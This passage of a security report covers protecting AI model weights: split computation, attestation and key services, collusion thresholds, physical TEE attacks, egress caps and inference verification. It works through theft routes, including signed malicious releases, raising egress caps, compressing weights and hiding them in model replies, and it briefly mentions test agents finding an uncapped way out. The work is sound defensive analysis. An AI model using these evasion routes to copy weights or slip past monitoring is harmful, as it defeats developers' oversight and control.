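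Many designs that split the work protect only the customer's data. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps prompts and answers inside a protected machine that the customer controls. The provider's ordinary chips do every multiplication that involves weights, so they hold all of the weights in readable form. The design therefore doesn't stop the provider's own administrators from copying the model.

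### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from numbers that none of them can see. Each party holds a secret share of every weight, so its share of the model is as large as the model. That share looks like random noise and, unlike a shard, reveals nothing by itself. If the design requires all the shares to reconstruct the weights, a thief would have to obtain every party's share.

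To add shared numbers, each party just adds its own shares, but multiplying them is harder. *CryptPEFT* (2025) describes the usual method, which uses up one Beaver triple, prepared in advance, for each multiplication. A triple consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c, all shared between the parties.

Suppose two parties want to multiply a weight w = 7 by an input x = 3, working with remainders after division by 17 as before. The answer should be 4, the remainder of 21. Their triple is a = 5, b = 12 and c = 9, the remainder of 5 × 12 = 60.

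| Number | Party 1's share | Party 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 10 | 10 |
| w = 7 | 16 | 8 |
| a = 5 | 2 | 3 |
| b = 12 | 4 | 8 |
| c = 9 | 15 | 11 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and announces the result. The announcements, 8 and 7, add up to 15, which is the same as −2. Both parties now know that x − a = −2, but a is random, so this tells them nothing about x.
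2. They do the same for w and b. The announcements are 12 and 0, so w − b = −5.
3. Party 1 computes 15 + (−2 × 4) + (−5 × 2) + (−2 × −5) = 7.
4. Party 2 computes 11 + (−2 × 8) + (−5 × 3) = −20, which is the same as 14.

The two results, 7 and 14, add up to 21, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 17. Each party has only a share of the answer and can use that share in the next calculation. The final term in step 3 is the product of the two announced differences, and only one party adds it.

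A dealer has to make the triples. If the dealer keeps a copy of a and b and also hears the announcements, they can work out both x and w. A company that ran the dealer and both parties under one administrator would gain very little protection from splitting the weights.

The method is slow because a language model does billions of multiplications for each token, and other steps, such as comparing two numbers, take even more messages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *From Models to Services*, that most tests stop at models about the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. The table also draws on *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which collects earlier benchmarks, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), which reports tests of a faster design on two graphics chips.

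| System | Parties | Model | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | 2 | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | About 8 minutes per token, without graphics chips | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* |
| PUMA | 3 | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | About 5 minutes per token | Zhou and colleagues |
| FuseFSS | 2 | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 5.6 seconds for a 16-token input, 8.9 seconds for 64 tokens | Ma and colleagues |
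| FuseFSS | 2 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 6.2 seconds for a 16-token input, 10.6 seconds for 64 tokens | Ma and colleagues |

The FuseFSS times are a big improvement, but they understate the work needed to protect weights. Ma and colleagues designed the system to hide prompts, and they treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise. The times also exclude preparation, which took another four to seven seconds and produced 69 to 160 gigabytes of single-use key material for each run. For the 64-token input to the seven-billion-weight model, the key material came to 134 gigabytes, nearly ten times the size of the model at two bytes per weight.

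Distance between the parties adds more delay. For BERT, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds with both chips in one place, and projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance link. So putting the parties in different organisations and cities makes collusion hardest, but it is also the slowest arrangement.

If processing time and key size grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 13 minutes and about ten terabytes of one-use keys to process 16 tokens. Simplifying the model is one way to reduce both. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) reduces each weight to a single bit and divides the work among the model's owner, the data's owner and a helper. The data's owner and the helper learn nothing about the weights as long as everyone follows the protocol, but the design has been shown only on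 BERT.

Secure multi-party computation could make sense for a small, very sensitive model that answers a few questions a day, but it is still far too expensive for a commercial service. Here too, the developer would have to destroy the original after splitting it among the holders. Protected hardware runs the model in memory that administrators can't read, and slows it by less than 7% according to the benchmarks in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

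## Letting only approved code read the weights

Splitting the weights doesn't stop an administrator who can read every machine. Confidential computing addresses this by processing data in hardware-protected memory that the server's own administrators cannot read. The developer decides in advance which programs may use the weights there. Administrators can still start, stop or unplug the server.

### How the key reaches approved code

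*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular), describes how such a system would work for AI models. The hardware has to block all other software, including the operating system, from the protected memory. It also has to switch off the debugging tools that would let someone watch a program run, and produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running.

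The hardware identifies code by its measurement, a short fingerprint computed from each piece of software in the order in which the pieces load. Suppose the firmware (the low-level software that starts the machine) has the fingerprint 4, the operating system 7 and the program that runs the model 6. For each piece, a security chip triples its running total, adds the new fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after division by 17:

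- Firmware: 3 × 0 + 4 = 4
- Operating system: 3 × 4 + 7 = 19, which leaves 2
- Model program: 3 × 2 + 6 = 12

If an administrator alters the operating system so that its fingerprint becomes 8, the final total is 15 instead of 12. With numbers this small, the administrator could also alter the model program to bring the total back to 12. Real systems use cryptographic functions, and nobody knows how to produce such a match with them.

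The weights then become available in these steps:

1. The developer puts the encrypted weights on ordinary storage. A key service, perhaps a hardware security module, holds the master key that unlocks the data key.
2. A server starts, measures its software and loads the model program into protected memory.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can open it, and the private key never leaves the protected memory.
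4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key.
5. The program sends this statement to the key service, along with the encrypted data key.
6. The key service checks that a genuine chip signed the statement, that debugging is off, and that the measurement is on its approved list.
7. If everything is in order, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the program's public key, and sends it back.
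8. The program recovers the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights inside the protected memory.

All of these messages pass through the ordinary part of the server, where an administrator can copy them. But the administrator can't decrypt the message containing the key to the weights without the private key. If the administrator substitutes a different program, its measurement will be different and the key service won't send the key.

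The weights still have to travel from the server's main processor to the AI chip. Some AI chips have their own protected memory, so the processor can send them the weights encrypted. With other chips, the processor's protected program takes sole control of the chip and sends it the weights unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't consider this arrangement fully secure.

As with split weights, the developer has to either destroy any readable copy left over from training or train the model in protected memory too, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights.

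### Where the trust goes

Once administrators can't read the weights, the people who matter are those who decide which code can.

| Who | How they could get the weights | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who approve the trusted code | Approve a program that copies the weights out | A second reviewer for every change |
| Whoever signs releases or runs the build server, which turns source code into finished programs | Sign a program that nobody reviewed | Two teams that build the program separately and compare results |
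| The key service's administrators | Add their own program to the approved list | A second administrator for every change to the list |
| The cloud provider, if it hosts the key service | Use the master key directly | A key service on the developer's own hardware, or in protected memory |
| The chip maker | Sign false statements, or build in a hidden flaw | Statements from two independent makers' chips |

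The key service is the easiest of these to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud service. The thief finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, edits the key's access policy, and decrypts the model. Anyone who can edit that policy can in effect read the weights, no matter how good the protected memory is.

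A developer can avoid relying on the cloud provider by running its own key service, but it is hard to build one that guards its keys and checks attestations correctly. The developer can also run the key service in protected memory, so that the key never exists outside that memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring protected memory for the key service. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

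Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions another possibility, in which other organisations check the trusted code and run independent key services. If the data key were split between a service run by the developer and one run by an outsider, a program would need approval from both to get the key, so an order from the developer's chief executive wouldn't be enough.

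### One engineer who can sign alone

Suppose the invented lab moves its inference servers and its researchers' tools into protected memory and stops all downloads. Two administrators must approve any change to the key service's rules. But approving each new measurement by hand slows down releases, so the key service accepts any program signed by the release team. Each of the team's 12 engineers can sign alone, so any one of them can approve a program to read the weights.

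Suppose one person who can sign new versions of the program adds a few lines that write the decrypted weights to the server's ordinary disk, then signs that version. The hardware measures it correctly and the signature is valid, so the key service sends the key. The program then writes out the whole model, giving that person a copy even though every control worked as designed.

| Route | One engineer can sign | Signing takes two |
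|---|---|---|
| Read the server's memory | Only by breaking the hardware | Only by breaking the hardware |
| Restore a backup, with three key holders | 4 | 4 |
| Steal the disks, with three key holders | 5 | 5 |
| Change the key service's rules | 2 | 2 |
| Release a program that copies out the weights | 1 | 2 |
| **Collusion threshold** | **1** | **2** |

At the earlier made-up rate of 0.5% a year, the chance that at least one of the 12 engineers is bad is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 5.8%. The chance that at least two are bad is about 0.16%. Requiring a second signature therefore cuts the risk by a factor of more than 30, if the engineers go bad independently.

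A code signature protects the weights only as well as the review behind it. If an engineer disguises a harmful change as a speed improvement and an honest colleague approves it, one malicious person is still enough to copy the model.

### Keeping the trusted code small

Reviewers, like approvers, get careless when requests pile up, so it helps to let as little code as possible read the weights. The program that loads and runs a model can be generic, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a well-designed one could serve many models and rarely need changing.

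Anthropic described a design of this kind in June 2025. A small trusted loader runs in its own virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The loader looks like an AI chip to the rest of the inference software, which sends it encrypted data and gets encrypted results back. Engineers can therefore change that software often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them.

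Anthropic called this early work and said it was too soon to forecast specific designs. It also said that ways for AI chips to share a server's encrypted memory weren't yet well established, so it would rely on its computing providers to secure the buildings and the software that keeps virtual machines apart. A provider's employee who controlled that software might therefore be able to get the weights. The number of people needed would depend on the provider's own rules.

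The build server needs protection too, because its administrator may be able to sign a program that doesn't match the code the engineers reviewed. The best check is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into the same program. Two teams can then build the program separately and compare the results byte for byte. If the key service required both teams' signatures, one corrupted build server wouldn't be enough to give unreviewed code access to the weights.

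Attackers can also compromise the build through outside software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that the tools for building programs for an earlier Intel technology were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with altered versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty system and adding only the components the program needs.

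Old releases are also a danger. Suppose engineers find a flaw in version 7 of the loader and replace it with version 8. If the key service still accepts version 7, a thief can run it, exploit the flaw and take the weights. Version 7 was properly reviewed and signed, so another signature rule wouldn't help. The lab has to quickly remove it from the approved list.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

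In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues name several gaps in current AI chips. One is that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the protected environment of the server's main processor, which another company may make, to isolate their memory and verify their code. Another is that chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed how these two gaps combine. Their attack, TEE.fail, works against the latest protected environments from both Intel and AMD. Because NVIDIA's system relies on those environments, the researchers could also break the attestation of its AI chips, according to SecurityWeek. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory. All three require physical access to the server, which can be easy for an insider to get. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM,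 reported that its attack needed only limited access to a server's motherboard and equipment costing less than 50 euros.

Intel replied on 28 October, in *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said it planned no mitigations for the same reason, The Hacker News (2025) reported. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, though these are likely to be expensive.

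The makers' position leaves the problem to whoever guards the building. In the invented lab, a technician with the right skills who is left alone with a running server might be able to copy the weights without an accomplice, which would bring the number of people needed back to one. The SL5 draft's rule that two people be present could raise it to two.

A thief who obtained a key that signs attestations could forge an attestation that approved code was running, and the key service would send the key that decrypts the weights to the thief's own machine. This could do more damage than reading a single server. To make the attack harder, the key service could accept attestations only from machines in the lab's inventory and require a second signature from a different maker's chip.

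### Shuffling the weights in the AI chip's memory

The AI chip's own memory is another weak point. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential computing controls who may read this memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who got past those controls, for instance with physical access to the chip, could therefore read the weights. Many servers don't use confidential computing at all. *CloakLM* cites a 10% to 20% increase in response time from using it, well above the increase of less than 7% in other benchmarks.

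Their own system, CloakLM, is a software-only defence that works with or without protected hardware. It leaves the weights readable but hides the order they belong in, in three ways:

- It loads the model's layers in random order.
- It scatters each layer over the chip's memory in two-megabyte pieces, and can rearrange them later.
- It fills the spare capacity of the link between the server and the chip with dummy traffic, which slows down copying.

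They tested it on graphics chips with three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, against a thief who already knew the model's architecture.

| Measure | Ordinary server | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Speed once the model is running | Baseline | No measurable difference |
| Extra loading time | None | About 1.1 seconds per gigabyte |
| One rearrangement of the pieces | None | About 1.5 seconds per chip |
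| Time to copy 48 gigabytes | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Most that a thief could piece together in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | About 64 megabytes |

If the loading time kept growing in proportion to model size, a one-terabyte model would take about 18 minutes longer to load. Rearranging the pieces too often slows the service, but doing it once every 1,500 processing steps made no noticeable difference.

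The thief in the last row tried the pieces in different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A smarter sorting method might do much better, since none of the weights are missing. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and accept that determined attackers may eventually get round the protection.

CloakLM does little about insiders who run the servers. Its protection depends on the server's operating system and drivers being trustworthy, and someone who controls them can look up where each piece is. An administrator could therefore still copy the model without help. The system is more useful against someone who can reach the hardware or a neighbouring machine but not the server itself.

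### Approved operations in the wrong order

The SL5 draft also warns of composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to leak data. Signing every piece of code doesn't prevent these attacks.

Running a model consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights, so any list of approved operations has to include that one. For example, a tiny layer might have four weights in two rows, (3, 5) and (2, 7). An input of (1, 0) produces 1 × (3, 5) + 0 × (2, 7) = (3, 5), which is the first row of weights. An input of (0, 1) produces the second row. In normal use, the result goes straight into the next layer and never leaves the chip. But if a hijacked server can stop after one multiplication and collect the result with an approved copying operation, it can read out the weights row by row without running any unapproved code.

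Thiergart and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is to have the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence, so a server can't stop halfway or insert a step. The second is for the developer to fuse many operations into one larger program and verify that it doesn't leak data, alone or in combination with the other programs. Fusing doesn't require the chip maker's cooperation, but may be harder for the developer to implement. Both remedies suit a service that does the same thing all day. The draft lists as an open question whether they are feasible for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals.

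The draft also asks for changes to the AI chips themselves:

- The chip, rather than the server, controls who can read its memory. It cuts off the server before decrypting anything, and restores access only after it has encrypted the results.
- Each chip has an identity built in at the factory, keeps its keys where the server can't reach them, and proves to other chips what it is before exchanging data.
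- Chips encrypt everything they send one another.
- A chip runs only signed code, down to the individual operations that make up a model.
- The chip's tamper protection may wipe readable data if it detects an attack.

With these features, a hijacked server could do little more than pass along encrypted data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips, already removes the need to trust the main processor. But commercial chips don't yet meet all of the requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues list it as uncertain whether suitable ones will arrive in time. Security features take years to develop and must be in the design before manufacturing begins, so AI companies need to press chip makers early. Under the draft, companies would test a sample of the chips when they arrive to confirm that the protections work.

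The draft's weight enclaves are isolated network zones for systems that read weights directly. Only tested and signed code could run in them, which would rule out interactive coding.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a large system on similar principles, although it protects users' data rather than model weights. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the design, explains how the company processes requests too demanding for a phone. The phone does the job that the key service does for weights, sending a request only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log.

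The servers accept only code signed by Apple and have no remote login or debugging tools, so even staff dealing with an outage cannot access them. Only logs and measurements of a fixed, approved type can leave the servers. Before a server enters service, several Apple teams check its hardware against independent records while an outside observer watches.

Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. That makes a malicious release risky for an insider, because the evidence stays in a log that nobody can quietly edit. But Apple can take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, and a thief could copy a model's weights in minutes. A lab using this approach could have its key service wait a few days after software is logged before accepting it, so that reviewers outside the release team have time to object.

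InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reported that Apple extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026. The servers there use Intel processors, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which NVIDIA says run with confidential computing. Apple is therefore in roughly the same position as an AI developer that rents its servers.

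Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several precautions in case confidential computing alone fails to stop people with privileged access to the servers. Apple treats all the software on the machine as something that must be trusted, so it opens that software to inspection. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on chips from at least two independent vendors, so a flaw or a corrupt employee at one vendor shouldn't be enough to defeat it. A tamper-evident ledger lists every server in the system, which should make it harder to add a rogue machine unnoticed.

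Apple alone approves the software, and its devices won't trust any other software, so Google's administrators can't add their own programs. Apple employees could still defeat the system if they were able to approve a bad release together. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

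## Limiting how much data can leave

A thief may still gain access to the whole model through a bad release, a careless approval or a flaw in a chip, but then has to get it out. An outbound limit, also called an egress bandwidth control, caps how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time. It works because weights are very large and most of what a model legitimately sends out is small. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of data, whatever method they used.

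Suppose the invented lab caps outbound traffic at one megabit per second. A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying all of it takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The cap applies no matter how many approvals the sender has.

| Cap | Time to send out 1 terabyte | Most the lab can send out in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 108 terabytes |
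| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 108 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 10.8 gigabytes |

### What the delay buys

A cap of one megabit per second would still let out almost four terabytes in a year, so it protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft in time or the model goes out of date first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day. A theft that takes d days then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^d. If p is 5%, a one-day theft succeeds 95% of the time and a 93-day theft 0.8% of the time. If p is 1%, the 93-day theft succeeds 39% of the time.

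Labs rarely know their own p, but they can estimate it by staging thefts. Thiergart and colleagues base their cap on a NIST control that requires regular tests of this kind.

The real delay may be much shorter than the file size suggests. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, though the evidence is stronger for 16, which they measured on a model with 1.5 billion weights. At those factors, a one-terabyte model would take one to six days to send out instead of 93. A cautious lab would therefore base its cap on the smallest copy worth stealing. For a 10-gigabyte copy to take 93 days, the cap would have to be 10 kilobits per second, which is slower than an old telephone modem.

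Separate caps also add up. If the lab runs the model at five sites, each with its own cap of one megabit per second, a thief who controls all five can take a fifth of the weights from each and finish in under 19 days. The lab therefore has to add up the caps on every exit from every place that holds the model.

### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft puts the cap around its weight enclaves, the zones for systems that read weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues set four rules for them:

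- Each enclave occupies a single physical facility.
- Enclaves have no direct network links with one another.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.
- Any transfer too large for the cap travels on encrypted physical media, such as drives, with safeguards along the way.

The cap on outgoing data has to be in hardware because an administrator or an intruder can change a software setting. A hardware limit holds even if nobody notices the attempt to copy the model.

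Data that leaves an enclave goes to a wider internal network, where staff can work with the model without accessing its weights. This network has no connection to the outside world. It can join several offices and data centres, but each link between them needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. A thief who got the weights out of an enclave would still have to get them out of the internal network.

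The cap in Thiergart and colleagues' draft applies only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. The draft leaves each company to choose a cap, based on the model's size and the attackers it expects, that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales". Two companies with the same model could therefore choose very different caps and both claim to follow the draft.

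The draft suggests ways to work under a low cap. A company can move work that needs a lot of data into the enclave, including research on a model's internal activations. It can also trim results before they leave, for example by sending the answer without the model's written reasoning. Or the protected model can send out only a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave can run it. A 2,000-token plan is about eight kilobytes, so a cap of one megabit per second would let out more than a million plans a day.

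This suits the draft's main use case, a lab that is close to automating its own AI research and gets more value from using a model internally than from serving customers. The draft's network has no publicly accessible systems, so a public chatbot couldn't run on it.

### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safety standards. It described most of its new security measures as established good practice, but in its report on them it called this one "a more unique, experimental control".

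The controls limit how much data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. To restrict the traffic, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. According to the report, Anthropic might eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection.

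Anthropic's remaining work included reducing exceptions to its security controls and ways to bypass them. Exceptions matter more for a cap on outgoing data than for most controls, because a thief needs only one uncapped route to copy out the whole model.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, says the controls make copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the cap, so outsiders can't tell how much slower. Copying three terabytes would take less than three days at 100 megabits per second and about nine months at one megabit per second. Anthropic didn't expect its ASL-3 protections to stop employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

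Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, still listed limits on outbound data among ten controls on model weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six, so the public can't tell whether the outbound limits have exceptions.

### Public services send out a lot of data

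Suppose the invented lab also sells access to its model, which writes 100 billion tokens a day for customers. At about four bytes per token, that is 400 gigabytes a day, so the one-terabyte model equals two and a half days of normal output. The average rate is 37 megabits per second, and any lower cap would cut customers off. If the lab set the cap at twice the average to cover busy hours, a thief who displaced all other traffic could send out the whole model in 30 hours. A service that produced images, audio or video would need a higher cap, because they take up far more space than text. The weights are not much larger than the outputs such a business must send, so the draft's condition fails.

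One remedy is to shrink the legitimate traffic. Language models predict text well, so software can use one to encode predictable words in very few bits, and a copy of the same model outside the protected zone can decode them. Rinberg and colleagues tested this with a small open model on real chat conversations. After extra training on the topic of the conversation, the model compressed the text to 9% of the size it would have at about 17 bits per token.

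They also tried having the large model rewrite its answers more briefly before compression, and a third method that sends no text at all:

1. A small model outside the protected zone drafts an answer and thinks of ten yes-or-no questions about it.
2. The large model inside can run the same small model, so it already knows the questions.
3. The large model sends out ten answers, which take up one bit each.
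4. The small model uses them to revise its draft.

The table applies their results to the lab's 100 billion tokens. The last row assumes that an average reply has 500 tokens.

| What leaves the protected zone | Data per day | Days of output that add up to 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 400 gigabytes | 2.5 |
| Compressed text | 19 gigabytes | 54 |
| Shortened and compressed text | 8 gigabytes | About 120 |
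| Ten yes-or-no answers per reply | 0.25 gigabytes | 4,000 |

With the ten-question method, customers would get answers closer in quality to a small model's than to those of the large model they are paying for. When Anthropic's small model Haiku asked its larger model Opus ten questions, Haiku fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that only Opus had got right on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On most of the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well by answering its own questions, so much of the gain didn't come from Opus.

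Compressing the text without changing it avoids this problem, but the two copies of the small model have to calculate exactly the same probabilities. Tiny rounding differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. A thief can also use the same methods to send more information per bit.

### Re-running a sample of the answers

Someone who controls the server that runs the model might hide pieces of the weights in replies that look normal, and the volume of traffic would not reveal the theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking that the model produced the replies.

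The check depends on how a model chooses each token. Suppose that after the words "The weather today is", the model gives "sunny" a probability of 60%, "cloudy" 30% and "wet" 10%. In one common method, the software divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into ranges of those sizes, so "sunny" gets 0 to 0.6, "cloudy" gets 0.6 to 0.9, and "wet" gets the rest. It then generates a random number from a recorded starting value, called a seed. If the number is 0.72, the model outputs "cloudy". Anyone who runs the same model with the same seed will get 0.72 again, and so should also get "cloudy". If the reply has "wet" there instead, the model probably didn't produce that word.

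Machines round numbers slightly differently, so the borders between ranges can move a little. If the random number is 0.6001, an honest server could write either "sunny" or "cloudy", and the check has to accept both. A thief could exploit this without being caught, but only at borderline tokens, which were about 2% of all tokens in the experiments.

The system works in five steps:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs every question and answer, with the seed and the version of the model.
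2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the logs.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each question and answer. This takes a single pass, which is several times more efficient than writing the answer one token at a time.
4. It scores each token by how likely an honest server was to choose it with that seed.
5. If too many tokens look unlikely, the security team can slow down the account, isolate the machine or investigate further.

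The sample can be small. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, the tokens that the check would accept could carry less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked tokens could, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. With one terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. At the invented lab, the theft would take about 500 days instead of two and a half. But if the thief could first shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, the theft at that lab would take between 5 and 31 days.

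The 0.5% is a calculated maximum for the tested prompts, not the result of attempted thefts. A real thief would probably fall short of that maximum on those prompts but might find others that produce more borderline tokens. The paper does not establish how many more.

False alarms could also be a problem. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even at 0.01%, checking all of the lab's 100 billion daily tokens would wrongly flag ten million of them. The security team would therefore have to look for patterns across accounts or machines, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each company.

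The method also rests on several assumptions, and the paper suggests ways to support them:

| What has to be true | Suggested protection |
|---|---|
| The verification server runs honest code | Simple code on isolated hardware, or several servers run by independent teams |
| The logs are complete and nobody has altered them | Tamper-evident logs, and a rule that every reply leaving the data centre must match a request |
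| Nobody can predict which replies the server will check | Choosing the sample inside protected hardware |
| Nobody can influence the seeds | A trusted random-number generator and a limit on retries |
| Nobody can steal the weights from the verification server itself | A much lower outbound cap on that server, which has to send out only its verdicts |

How many people a theft would need depends on who administers the inference servers and the verification server. If one team runs both, a single administrator can hide the weights in replies and fake the checks. If separate teams run them, the thief needs someone from each team or has to copy the weights at the slower rate the checks allow. The method doesn't detect information hidden in other signals, such as the timing of replies.

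### Drives and the people who set the cap

A network cap doesn't stop someone from copying data to a drive and carrying it out, so Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude insiders with physical access. At one gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte to a drive takes about 17 minutes. Blocking the machines' ports helps, as does having two people in the room at all times.

The enclave rules make limits on outgoing data harder to enforce, because they require staff to carry large transfers out on drives. A guard who sees drives leave every week can't tell by looking whether one holds what the paperwork lists. Encryption protects the contents only if the courier can't get the key, for example because the destination's key service releases it only to approved machines. But a thief who prepares the drive can leave the files unencrypted or use a key they already know. The lab therefore needs a second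 person, or a machine the first person doesn't control, to encrypt the drive and check what is on it.

Another weak point is whoever can change the cap. An administrator who raises it to 10 gigabits per second needs only 13 minutes before putting it back. For the invented lab's one-terabyte model, with a cap of one megabit per second, the routes compare like this:

| What the thieves do | People needed | Time to copy the model |
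|---|---|---|
| A researcher with approved access sends the files over the network | 1 | 93 days |
| An administrator who can change the cap alone, and can read the weights, raises it | 1 | 13 minutes |
| The same, if two administrators must agree to the change | 2 | 13 minutes |
| A researcher alone in the room copies the files to a drive | 1 | 17 minutes |
| The same, if a second authorised person must be present and would object | 2 | 17 minutes |

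The cap doesn't change the number of people in the first row, so the lab's collusion threshold, counted only in people, is still one. But the researcher now has to go unnoticed for three months. The cap therefore helps most when every faster route needs at least two people.

A cap on outgoing data is harder to change when hardware enforces it, because someone has to go to the equipment to replace or bypass it. The lab also has to make sure that all traffic goes through that equipment. Backup links, monitoring tools and software updates can all provide another way out, as OpenAI's software-installation service did for its test agents in July.

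### Training across several sites

The rules for weight enclaves would make it very hard to train one model in several places at once. During training, each group of chips works out how the weights should change, and the groups then combine their results. These results, called gradients, contain one number for every weight, so they are about as large as the model, and a cap that stops the weights from leaving would also stop the gradients.

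If the invented lab trained its trillion-weight model at two sites and stored each gradient value in one byte, sending one set of gradients between them under the cap would take 93 days. Large training runs combine gradients many thousands of times. A 90-day run that used a daily courier to carry encrypted drives could combine them only 90 times.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that each site could run reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks, and exchange gradients with the other sites once a day on physical media. A developer could instead do all its training at one site, but would have to find enough space and electricity there.

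The cap would also make it harder to split a finished model between sites. In the earlier example of a model divided into blocks of layers, each block passed about 20 kilobytes to the next for every token, roughly 5,000 times the size of the token's text. One megabit per second would allow about six tokens a second across all users. A lab could therefore split the weights among teams in the same building, but not easily among companies in different cities.

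Thiergart and colleagues list the ban on fast links between enclaves as an open question. They are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and have asked for outside analysis. If no one can, they want ideas for training a model with couriers carrying the gradients.

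## What researchers need and what the controls cost them

Sending gradients by courier would slow down only the largest training runs. Most researchers work with an existing model, and how much the controls slow them down depends on what they want to do with it. Very few need to have a copy of its files.

### Five kinds of access

| Task | What the researcher does | Does the researcher need to hold the files? |
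|---|---|---|
| Prompting through an interface | Sends inputs and reads outputs | No, and the researcher's own code can run anywhere |
| Fine-tuning | Supplies examples and settings, and sometimes a new way of scoring answers | No, but the training program has to run near the weights |
| Reading activations | Records the numbers that pass between layers | No, but the recording code has to run near the weights |
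| Editing weights | Changes chosen weights to see how the model's behaviour changes | No, but the editing code has to run near the weights |
| Copying checkpoints | Moves or duplicates whole files | Rarely, because software can copy them from one approved machine to another |

Some developers already let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on new examples, without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer's software does the training, and the new weights stay on the developer's servers. A researcher who wants to score the model's answers in a new way must also supply code, which runs next to the weights.

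Researchers can edit weights by sending very little data. To test whether one part of a model makes it refuse requests, a researcher might set that part to zero and repeat the requests. The instruction is only a few kilobytes of incoming data, so a cap on outgoing data doesn't affect it.

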